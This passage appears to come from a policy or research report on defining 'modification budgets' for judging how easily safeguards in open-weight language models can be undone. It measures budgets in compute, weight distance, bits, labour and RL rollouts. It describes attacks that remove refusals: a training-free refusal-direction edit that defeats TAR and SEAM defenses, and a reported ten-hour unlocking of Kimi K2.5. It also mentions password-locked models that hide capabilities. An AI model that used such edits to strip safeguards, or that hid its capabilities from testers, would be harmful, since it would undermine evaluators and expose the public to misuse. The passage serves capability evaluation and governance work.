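The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so with weights (1, 1) the network returns x whenever x is positive. Changing the weights to (10, 0.1) moves them about 9 units but leaves the output the same, because the second weight cancels the effect of the first. Changing them from (1, 1) to (1, −1) moves them only 2 units but reverses the sign of the output. A budget of 5 units would therefore rule out the first change and allow the second.

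The same reversal can also require a weight change of almost any size. Flipping the sign of the second weight moves the weights 0.2 units if we start from (10, 0.1) and 20 units if we start from (0.1, 10), although both pairs describe the same function. Large language models allow similar rescaling in many of their layers. A developer could therefore multiply the distance an attacker has to move the weights without changing any of the model's answers, but the attacker could undo this by scaling the weights back.

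Rank and description length depend less on how a network's units are scaled. If a developer rescales the units, every modification of the old version has a counterpart of the same rank in the new one. The counterpart's description is longer by at most the few lines of code that convert one version into the other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that the choice of programming language similarly changes their measure by at most a constant.

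Distance may not be a useful guide to how hard a safeguard is to undo. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested a claim by Siddiqui and colleagues that erased knowledge is harder to recover when unlearning has moved the weights farther. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models to recover the lost knowledge. On the smaller model, two methods moved the weights almost equally far, by 0.75 and 0.77 units, but fine-tuning raised the score for recovered knowledge by 0.12 with one method and by 0.42 with the other.

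Across 30 models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean perfect prediction. The correlation between recovery and a measure of which weights had moved was −0.78. When the researchers left out models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

The better measure is whether the change falls on weights that matter more for the material the model should forget than for the material it should keep. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so training on ordinary text hardly affects weights that ordinary text doesn't activate. Distance ignores this, and random changes that wreck the model also score highly on it. The exact correlations are uncertain because they come from only thirty small models, and the distances describe the developer's change, not the attacker's. Still, if distance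 barely predicts how hard an attack will be, it is a weak basis for a budget.

### How few trained parameters are enough

Counting trained parameters avoids the problem of scale. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and other researchers chose parameters at random and trained only those. They compared the result with the pre-trained model and with the same model after full fine-tuning:

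*gap recovered = (score with k trained parameters − pre-trained score) ÷ (fully fine-tuned score − pre-trained score)*

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The best parameter-efficient methods normally train several orders of magnitude more parameters than the smallest of these sets. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

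A logistic curve fits the relationship, so the score rises more slowly near the top. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of k, and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it reaches 99% only at about 130,000. A budget set in this unit therefore depends heavily on the threshold score.

The random choice of parameters makes the result more informative. Nobody selected weights known to matter for the task, so the ability must have been easy to reach by changing weights in many parts of the network. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits (200 bytes), which is less than the 545-byte program that improved Olmo3-32B's school maths. The parameter counts are upper bounds, because fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

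Training a small number of parameters can still take a lot of work. The trainer still needs good examples, and training 100 parameters takes roughly two-thirds of the compute of training all the model's parameters, as with LoRA. RL fine-tuning can also work with very few trained parameters, but it still needs all the rollouts and grading.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Among the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training data at middle lengths, and stored weights at the longest.

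Program length also shows how much a developer's later training can change the budget. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. For the finished version, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. The later training included the training data for the maths test, which may explain part of this drop.

Program length describes a finished modification, while the excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues describes what the model absorbed during training.

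Donoway and colleagues explain the EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, but Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer takes fewer bits if the model gave it a higher probability. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The EDL is the number of bits she sent minus the number she would need to send the same number of new answers using the final model's predictions.

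Suppose the model can already respond to a task in eight ways, assigns them equal probability, and would give a different answer to the first question under each. The correct answer then has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It also rules out the other seven ways, so encoding later answers takes no bits. The EDL is 3 bits however many examples follow.

Now suppose that the task consists of K unrelated facts that the model doesn't know. Each example teaches one fact at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n examples, the expected EDL is roughly:

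*EDL ≈ K × Δ × [ 1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K) ]*

With 100 facts worth 5 bits each, the two cases compare as follows:

| Examples | Eliciting: total bits | Eliciting: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 132 | 1.32 |
| 179 | 3 | 0.02 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 500 | 0.50 |

The bits per example fall from the start if the ability is latent, but rise at first if the model has to learn it, because a model trained on only a few examples has absorbed little that helps with new questions and still fails most of them. They peak at about 1.8 examples per fact, then fall as the examples repeat facts the model has learned. A tester can calculate EDL from ordinary training logs and a test set, so it is practical to use the shape of the curve to tell the two cases apart.

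*Bits That Count* (2026) reports distinct patterns for eliciting and teaching in real models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Reaching a comparable score took orders of magnitude less information by eliciting than by teaching, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough. To test the cause, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a related skill. This reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one.

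Real curves can be harder to read than the toy ones. A model often learns the expected answer format first, so the bits per example may fall early even when it still has to learn the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. A rule that applies to 1% of the test questions contributes only 1% of its value to the average, so a tester worried about one dangerous skill should use questions that need that skill. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning so far.

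### Removing refusals without training

Removing a model's tendency to refuse is a hard case for any budget based on training, because it can be done without any gradient steps. In models with refusal training, a single direction in the network's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses. Someone who has the weights can edit them to remove the effect of that direction.

The edit has rank one in each matrix it alters. If a matrix with 4,096 columns uses all directions about equally, removing one direction takes away 1/4,096 of its squared size, so the matrix changes by 1/64, or about 1.6%, of its overall size. Storing the direction at 16 bits per number takes 8 kilobytes, and the edit trains no parameters.

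Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this edit and another attack without training on models with two safeguards, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Before the attacks, the defended models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests in nearly every test. Afterwards they answered between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test set. The next table shows the results of the edit alone on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

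| Test set | Safeguard | Before the edit | Any of 96 versions | One version chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% | 84% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% or 68% | 30% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% | 8% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% or 77% | 40% |

The fourth column counts a request as answered if at least one of 96 versions of the edit got a harmful answer. Where the paper reports two figures, the table gives both. The single edits did much worse in several cases, so the headline figures partly reflect a search over versions. But each version takes little compute to try, and the edit did little damage to the model. When one version was applied to every input, scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

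*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that similar attacks substantially increased harmful answers from three other open-weight models, one of which had received safety training starting in pre-training. It recommends testing changes to prompts, internal activity and weights before release. A budget stated only in gradient steps, training compute or trained parameters doesn't count training-free edits, so anyone who uses one has to list those edits separately among the allowed operations.

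But small edits don't reveal every hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities behind a password, as Greenblatt's team did. Fine-tuning recovered the capabilities best, and putting solved examples in the prompt worked fairly well. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, was ineffective. If testers try only small edits and fail, they learn little about what fine-tuning would bring out.

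### Does anyone pay in these units?

A limit on the size of the change has one advantage over a limit on money, which is that it could support a proof. Suppose a network's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then:

*change in output ≤ L × distance*

No modification within the budget could do more than this, whatever method an attacker used. Such a proof would give a lower bound on the elicitation cost, which failed attacks can't provide. But known bounds of this kind are far too loose to be useful for large networks. L also depends on how the network is written. In the two-weight example with an input of 1, a tiny step changes the output by at most 1.4 times the step's length when it starts from (1, 1), and by at most 10 times when it starts from (10, 0.1).

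Measuring the change in bits gives a firmer guarantee, because a 4,358-bit description can't contain the answers to 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A change that small can't add a broad ability, so bits are the best of these units for distinguishing a latent ability from an absent one.

The main objection is that distance doesn't measure how hard a change is for an adversary to make. A larger learning rate moves the weights farther with no extra effort, as in Feng and colleagues' runs. A model that is safe within 5 units of its original weights may be unsafe at 6, and the extra distance doesn't itself make the change harder for an attacker to reach. Rank and bits are not much better measures of difficulty, since neither counts the work of finding the change. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that comparing testers' elicitation with what human adversaries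 could achieve means comparing labour and skills.

A fine-tuning provider can enforce a limit on rank or the number of trained parameters, but such a limit probably does little to prevent customers from eliciting latent abilities. Even a rank-one change to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix trains 8,192 parameters, which is within the range that recovered 95% of the gap when researchers trained randomly chosen parameters.

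A cap may do more to limit teaching. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If the same holds for the weights that LoRA adds, 10 million trained parameters could store about 2.5 megabytes. That is far less than a large collection of scientific papers but about as much as five novels in plain text, so a customer could still teach the model a good deal about one narrow subject.

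## Expertise and hours of skilled work

The March 2024 version of California's SB 1047 set a modification budget by specifying who makes the modifications. It counted a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, lists the harms that the capability had to enable, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

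The definition didn't specify which experts it meant, how long they could work or what resources they could use. Two engineers with a weekend might only manage to remove refusals, while fifty engineers with a year and a large cluster could train a new model. The definition did limit the upper end, because the capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and a team that could build everything itself wouldn't need the model. But it still allowed any amount of effort between a weekend and a year.

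The full clause, in the 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), referred to experts "intending to demonstrate those abilities". That sounds like safety testers, who want to succeed and have no reason to hide their work. The bill also required developers to describe how their tests incorporated modifications by such experts. The 5 June text kept the clause. Under that text, a model no longer counted as a derivative of the original once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original training compute, but the clause about experts didn't refer to this limit.

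Two weeks later, amendments proposed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the experts and the term "hazardous capability". Developers would instead have to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm" and describe how their tests dealt with post-training modifications. The version that the California Legislature passed in August also left out the experts, and asked for a testing procedure that takes "reasonable care" to evaluate the risk. The early wording was vague about the experts, but it ruled out judging a model by prompts alone. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that a few days of testing by its own engineers was reasonable, and the text would not settle whether it was.

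### Two kinds of skill

A budget in skilled labour counts hours of work by people at a stated level of skill. It needs separate entries for machine-learning skill and domain skill because neither can replace the other. Machine-learning engineers choose the training recipe, get the training to run and find out why a run failed. Domain experts, such as chemists, pick out good training material and recognise wrong answers. A chemist may never get the training to run, and an engineer who knows no chemistry can train a model to answer questions about it without noticing that the answers are nonsense.

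*labour budget = (machine-learning hours and level, domain hours and level, calendar time, materials available at the start)*

Calendar time is a separate entry because ten people working for one day use as much labour as one person working for ten days. If the data budget already includes the hours spent on curation, the labour budget shouldn't include them too.

"Expert" also needs a definition. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) has useful definitions of levels of expertise. It is a guide for laboratories that test the security of chip cards under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products. The last column of the next table adapts its levels to machine learning.

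| Level | Smartcard guide | Equivalent for modifying a model |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | No particular expertise | Can use a finished model |
| Proficient | Can follow an available procedure if it describes the adjustments in detail | Can run published training code and change the settings that its instructions explain |
| Expert | Can implement a newly published attack from a paper, or devise a new one | Can do the same for a new method of modifying a model |

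The guide also has a level for multiple experts, which laboratories may use only when an attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as machine learning and virology. An attack that needs two machine-learning engineers wouldn't qualify.

### Why hours at different levels don't convert

It would be convenient to have an exchange rate, so that one expert hour equalled, say, six novice hours. The total time for a job is the sum of the times for its steps:

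*H(level) = Σ t(step, level)*

If someone at a given level would never finish one of the steps, t is infinite for that step, and so is the total. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Step | Layman | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get published training code to run | 20 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Collect and check the examples | 15 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| Work out why the safeguard still holds | Never | 60 hours | 8 hours |
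| Total | Never | 71 hours | 14 hours |

An exchange rate of about six layman hours to one expert hour would work for the first two steps, since the layman needs 35 hours and the expert 6. No rate is meaningful for the third step, and adding more laymen wouldn't help if none of them can tell what went wrong.

People can learn, so "never" may only mean "not yet". The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise, and someone who works on a problem full time for a year will hardly still be a layman at the end. A labour budget should therefore state the level of expertise at which people start and count the hours they spend learning. A budget of a few weeks leaves little time to learn, so "never" is a fair description, but the starting level matters much less when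 the budget is several years.

### The attack-potential method

IT security has had to deal with the same problem for much longer. A laboratory that certifies a product under the Common Criteria has to decide what kind of attacker the product should withstand, and it does this by scoring attacks on five factors:

- elapsed time, meaning how long it takes to find and use a weakness
- specialist expertise
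- knowledge of the product's design, from public to closely guarded
- window of opportunity, meaning how much access to the product the attack needs
- equipment

Each factor gets a number of points, and the sum is the attack potential that the attack requires. The evaluator compares this sum with the attack potential of the assumed attacker, which can be Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. A product is resistant at a given level if no attacker of that level can exploit its weaknesses. A capability definition with a modification budget has the same form, with the attacker's level as the budget.

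On the general scale, elapsed time earns up to 19 points, expertise up to 8, knowledge up to 11 and window of opportunity up to 10, according to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices. The smartcard version scores an attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card, and then adds the two scores. These are its official points for time and expertise:

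| Factor | Level | Discovery | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |

In the discovery column, a layman who works for more than four months gets 6 points, and so does an expert who works for less than a day. This looks like the exchange rate that the previous table ruled out, but evaluators who use the method as intended avoid that mistake. They score a particular attack, and can't give it a layman's score if no layman could complete it. But a total by itself, as in "this model withstands attackers with 6 points", doesn't distinguish between the two people. A capability definition can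 borrow the five factors, but it should keep them separate instead of adding them up.

The Common Criteria methodology says its numbers are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. The general and smartcard versions already weight the factors very differently. On the general scale, the maximum score for time is more than twice that for expertise. For discovering an attack on a smartcard, expertise can earn slightly more than time. There is no reason to expect either set of weights to suit language models.

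The method is more helpful about what an attacker can be expected to know. At the two lowest levels of testing, evaluators need only the knowledge found in security mailing lists and regular bulletins, not in conference papers or university theses. From the third level up, their search includes such research. This boundary would matter a lot for AI models, because much of the knowledge about undoing safeguards comes from research papers. A tester who plays an unskilled attacker therefore has to decide whether that attacker would read those papers.

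Security evaluators also budget their own time. The Joint Interpretation Library expects testing a new chip against the strongest class of attacker to take about three person-months. The European standard described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task needs, so that a laboratory can plan an evaluation of fixed length. Developers who test AI models could do the same and publish the hours and skill levels with the result.

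### Ten expert hours on Kimi K2.5

According to secondary accounts of an April 2026 safety evaluation, evaluators cut the refusals of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 100% to 5% using less than $500 of compute and about 10 hours of expert work. At any wage above $50 an hour, the labour would have cost more than the compute, so a budget in FLOP or processor-hours would leave out the larger expense.

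The smartcard points can be used to score this modification. If the expert's ten hours fell within one day, discovery gets 6 points, 1 for time and 5 for expertise. Knowledge adds nothing, assuming the expert needed only public information. If the same ten hours were spread over three weeks while the expert waited for training runs to finish, time would get 3 points and the total would be 8. If a proficient person could then repeat the work within a day by following written instructions, that would add 3 points for time and 2 for expertise. Both phases together would then come to 11 or 13 points, out of a possible 29 for time and expertise. These totals leave out access and equipment, which should matter little when anyone can download the weights and rent processors.

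By this measure the modification is fairly easy, but most of the discovery score comes from the need for an expert, and the ten hours leave out the expert's years of training and any code from earlier projects. For smartcards, the rating has to reflect how hard the attack would be for people outside the laboratory, who don't have its internal procedures. Someone equally skilled but without ready-made tools might need several times as long to unlock Kimi K2.5.

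A fall in refusals also doesn't show that a model has a dangerous capability. A model that answers 95% of harmful requests may still answer many of them wrongly, and it takes domain skill to tell which. The budget for an evaluation of dangerous knowledge would need a second entry for the hours biologists or chemists spend judging the answers and, if the answers are poor, improving the training material.

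The hours an expert needs for a job don't show how many a novice would need. Even a proficient person might need fifty hours for the same job, or might never manage it without instructions.

Three person-months is about 480 hours, nearly fifty times the ten hours spent on Kimi K2.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, since testers can stop once they succeed, and ten hours were evidently enough. But if ten hours of expert work had failed to reduce the refusals, that failure would have been weak evidence that the safeguard was strong.

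### Discovering a modification and repeating it

The smartcard guide separates discovery from repetition because the people who rely on its certificates need to know what an attack costs once a script for it is on the internet. The guide assumes that the discoverer writes step-by-step instructions and that a different attacker follows them. The second attacker can then often manage with less time, expertise and knowledge. With D for the hours of discovery and R for the hours of repetition, an attacker's own labour is:

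*hours = D + R if nobody has shared the method*

*hours = R if somebody has*

Suppose that a modification takes an expert 200 hours to devise, but a proficient person can reproduce it in 5 hours once the method is published. Under a definition with a 50-hour budget, the model would lack the capability before publication and have it afterwards, although the model hasn't changed. A claim about how many hours a modification takes therefore needs a date, just as a money budget does.

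For open-weight models, R can be close to zero. Under a Joint Interpretation Library rule, if the first attack on a smartcard reveals a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack normally gets no points, because the instructions already contain the key. An unlocked model is similar, because the result of the modification is a file that can be copied. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute an open-weight model. Someone who downloads an unlocked copy of Kimi K2.5 doesn't need the machine-learning skill to unlock it, but does need the means to run a very large model.

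GlobalPlatform notes that attacks on connected devices can scale catastrophically, but that manufacturers regularly patch these devices. Smartcards are often hard or impossible to update. Open-weight models have both problems, because one successful modification can serve everybody and a developer can't patch the copies that people already have.

However, people who discover a method don't always share it. The smartcard guide calls its own assumption of full sharing a worst case, because criminals who attack cards for profit would have to share with their rivals. An intelligence service that finds a way to restore a model's dangerous knowledge would probably keep it secret. Researchers do publish their methods, so a budget based on repetition is safer for modifications that interest them. A secret method that took 200 hours to find might also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*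 warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the technical ideas behind AI models.

For smartcards, the certification bodies agree on a date after which an attack counts as mature and evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. But a known attack doesn't always work unchanged on a new target, and the guide counts adapting a complex attack to a specific countermeasure as expert work. The same probably holds for a model with a new safeguard. A published method for undoing ordinary refusal training reduces the skilled work needed to modify any model with that kind of training, but if a safeguard blocks the method, the next attacker has to do discovery work again. Software can sometimes do the adapting, since trying many versions of one edit, as Kuo and colleagues did, requires more repetition than skill.

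### RAND's tiers for stealing weights

When a developer keeps the weights private, an attacker has to steal them before making any modification that needs them. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues group possible thieves by operational capacity. Irregular, a co-author's company, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the tiers range from opportunistic criminals who want money to state operations with very large resources. The report identifies 38 attack methods, estimates how feasible each would be for the different groups, and proposes five security levels for developers.

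The fifth and highest tier covers top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Such an operation is roughly equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and state infrastructure built up over decades. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year for two years, the total would be 4 million hours, or 400,000 times the labour reported for Kimi K2.5.

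Each tier describes a whole operation, with its people, skills, time, money and prior access, instead of adding points, so nobody has to decide how many amateurs equal one specialist. But real groups may not fit the tiers. A small group could have one outstanding engineer and almost no money.

RAND's tiers also cover the wrong skills for a modification budget. The top tier's professions include cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations, which help someone obtain the weights but not change them. A criminal group might steal a model without knowing how to fine-tune it, though it could sell the weights to someone who does. An operation with $1 billion could hire machine-learning experts, so labour is unlikely to limit modification at that tier. SB 1047 had a similar imbalance. Its final version required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent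 threats", defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, but it had no comparable description of the people who might modify a model.

### Whether AI agents supply the skill

Measuring the budget in expertise or hours of skilled work assumes that the skill has to come from people. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools over many steps, might write the training code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Machine-learning expertise is therefore a fragile barrier, according to the 2026 argument about open-weight biology models. AI companies are openly trying to build models that can automate AI research, and fine-tuning a model is an early part of that job. If a capable agent can do the engineering, tamper resistance depends largely on the cost of compute.

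California's legislators had anticipated something like this. By June 2024, SB 1047 required developers to describe how their tests addressed the possibility that a model could be used to modify models or create new ones. The bill's final version kept this requirement but no longer mentioned experts.

Software already does some of the labour. Hossain and colleagues used a program to choose attack settings, which would otherwise require someone experienced in setting learning rates, and O'Brien and colleagues used language models to prepare text. Experts designed the process in both cases, so automation reduced the expert hours needed but did not eliminate them.

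How much skill an agent supplies also depends on which agent the attacker can use. NIST, the American standards institute, tested whether models could turn software flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, failed in all 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Writing exploits isn't machine-learning engineering, and agents may well do better at fine-tuning, which has far more public documentation. But a gap like this would matter to an attacker. As Hadley notes, a developer that keeps control of its model can see who is using it for what and withdraw it, so asking such a model to unlock another risks refusal or discovery. An open-weight agent running on the attacker's own hardware avoids that risk but may be less skilled.

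Even a good agent can need human help with long tasks. NIST also uses a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and that any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. If a person catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, the success rate per step rises to 99% and the chance of finishing to about 72%. The person might need only an hour or two, but they must notice that something has gone wrong, which is the step that a layman could never complete in the earlier example. An agent that recognises its own mistakes would remove this need. A layman can also let the agent start again when a failed attempt costs little, as in fine-tuning a small model.

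This suggests that the remaining hours of human work will be hardest to replace where failures are hard to detect. An agent can easily check whether a model still refuses requests, but checking whether its advice on an unfamiliar laboratory procedure is correct is much harder. Agents may therefore replace machine-learning skill sooner than domain skill, which is another reason to count hours of each separately.

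The substitution is possible to measure. Testers could give the same modification to laymen alone, laymen with an agent, and experts, all with the same compute and the same deadline:

*share of the gap closed = (success with agent − success alone) ÷ (expert success − success alone)*

If laymen succeed 5% of the time alone and 50% with an agent, while experts succeed 80% of the time, the agent closes 60% of the gap. This result would hold only for that modification and agent, and a better agent could make it obsolete within months. A labour budget should therefore name the agents it allows and give a date. "Forty hours by a proficient engineer" meant something different before capable coding agents existed, and a developer who tests without them may overestimate the skill an attacker needs.

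## Budgets for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

RL fine-tuning needs tasks and a grader but no written answers, so it suits an actor who can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. OpenAI used RL when it tested how dangerous its gpt-oss model could become. RL also uses different resources, so a budget written for supervised fine-tuning omits much of the work.

### The costs of one update

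An RL run repeats one cycle many times. The software draws a batch of tasks, and the model makes a group of rollouts for each task, often between 4 and 16. If a task involves tools, such as running code, each rollout also needs an environment, meaning a working copy of whatever the model acts on. A grader scores the finished rollouts. The software then compares each score with the others in its group and updates the weights. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates:

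*advantage of a rollout = (its score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

| Part of the update | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Hours spent writing or collecting them |
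| Rollouts | Compute for every token the model generates |
| Environment | Hours spent building it, and computing time whenever a rollout uses it |
| Grader | Very little for a program that compares answers, more for a grading model, wages for a human expert |
| Weight update | Compute for every token the model trains on |

The number of examples is a poor measure of a reinforcement-learning budget, because one task can yield any number of rollouts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, on a single problem. Its score on 500 harder problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each, making 1,024 rollouts. One problem gave its best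 result at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million rollouts.

Counting only the one training problem also leaves out the search for it. To rank the candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps, which at the same settings is another half a million rollouts. The choice of problem did not matter very much, since 12 of the 14 they tried individually raised the score by at least 28 points.

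Much of the gain didn't depend on the problem. When the researchers rewarded only variety in the model's output, without grading any answers, the score still reached 63.4%. Part of the improvement came from the model learning to format its answers as expected. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained only 5 points from training on one of the same problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

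### Estimating the compute

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6:

*compute ≈ 2 × N × (tokens generated) + 6 × N × (tokens trained on)*

With 1,000 tasks, 16 rollouts per task and 10,000 tokens per rollout, a model generates 160 million tokens. If it has 32 billion active parameters and trains on all of them:

*rollouts: 2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

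*updates: 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

The total for one pass through the tasks is about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration of the same length per task would take about a twentieth as much. By the same formula, the single-problem run used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if its rollouts averaged 1,000 tokens. That is nearly twice the compute of the biology attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although the single-problem run trained a much smaller model.

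At the speed and H100 price assumed earlier, 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about 28 processor-hours and costs $78. The real cost is probably higher, because a model generates text one token at a time and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data. If generation ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the rollouts would take 71 hours and the updates 21, and the total cost would be about $250.

The algorithm also affects how much compute training takes. PPO, an older method, typically needs a second model of the same size to predict scores. Many recipes run a copy of the original model over every rollout to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it, which adds about 2 operations per parameter per token. Other recipes skip the update for groups in which every rollout got the same score, so the model trains on fewer tokens than it generates.

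Feng and colleagues measured the compute used by RL and supervised fine-tuning on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their RL attacks took 1.33 to 1.83 H200-hours for 100 steps, and their supervised attacks took 1.00 to 1.83 H200-hours for 500 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an RL step took five to six times as long as a supervised step. At Ornn's September price, each run cost between $4.50 and $8.50. RL made the models more willing to answer harmful requests than supervised fine-tuning did, and it damaged their general abilities less.

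These processor-hours leave out the grader and the environment. The RL attacks needed no written answers because an existing model scored the rollouts, and they needed no environment because the tasks were plain questions. For tasks with tools, preparation can cost far more than compute. Suppose the 1,000 tasks need 50 environments, and each environment takes an engineer four hours to prepare. At $50 an hour, the environments cost $10,000, more than a hundred times the calculated price of the compute.

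### The starting success rate

Whether the 16,000 rollouts achieve anything depends largely on how often the model already succeeds. If every rollout in a group fails, all the scores equal the mean, every advantage is zero, and the grades give the model nothing to learn from. Let p be the chance that a single rollout succeeds. If attempts are independent:

*chance that a group of k rollouts contains a success = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

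| p | Chance with 16 rollouts | Tasks with a success, out of 1,000 | Rollouts per task for a 97% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 972 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 560 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 149 | 355 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 16 | 3,570 |

The same budget may therefore fully elicit one ability and not elicit another at all. A task at p = 0.001 would need about 220 times the compute to have the same chance of success as at p = 0.2. On Wang and colleagues' single problem, the model already gave the reference answer in 6.3% of its attempts before training, so about 41% of groups of eight attempts should have contained a success.

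Each early success makes further successes more likely, so a few can start a rise in the model's success rate, but they can also disappear. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a model's ability to solve tasks that it solves only through repeated sampling is fragile under RL with a limited number of rollouts (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer). The paper recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such tasks and sharpening it only where successes are already visible.

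The distribution of success rates across tasks is more useful than the mean. A model that always solves 200 of 1,000 tasks and never solves the other 800 has a mean success rate of 20%, but none of its GRPO groups contains both successes and failures, so none provides a training signal.

A low success rate also makes grading errors more harmful. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. At p = 0.2, about 4% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. At p = 0.001, about 91% are wrong, so training mostly reinforces wrong answers that the grader accepts.

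### Raising the success rate

Partial credit helps when a task has several steps. If a model gets each of five steps right a quarter of the time, it completes all five in about one rollout in 1,000. A grader that also rewards the first step would reward at least one rollout in 99% of groups of 16. But judging intermediate work takes more domain skill, and a model may learn to collect partial credit without finishing the task. Feng and colleagues saw a similar problem with their grader, which could give high scores to answers that people would judge harmless. They used a different model for the final evaluation.

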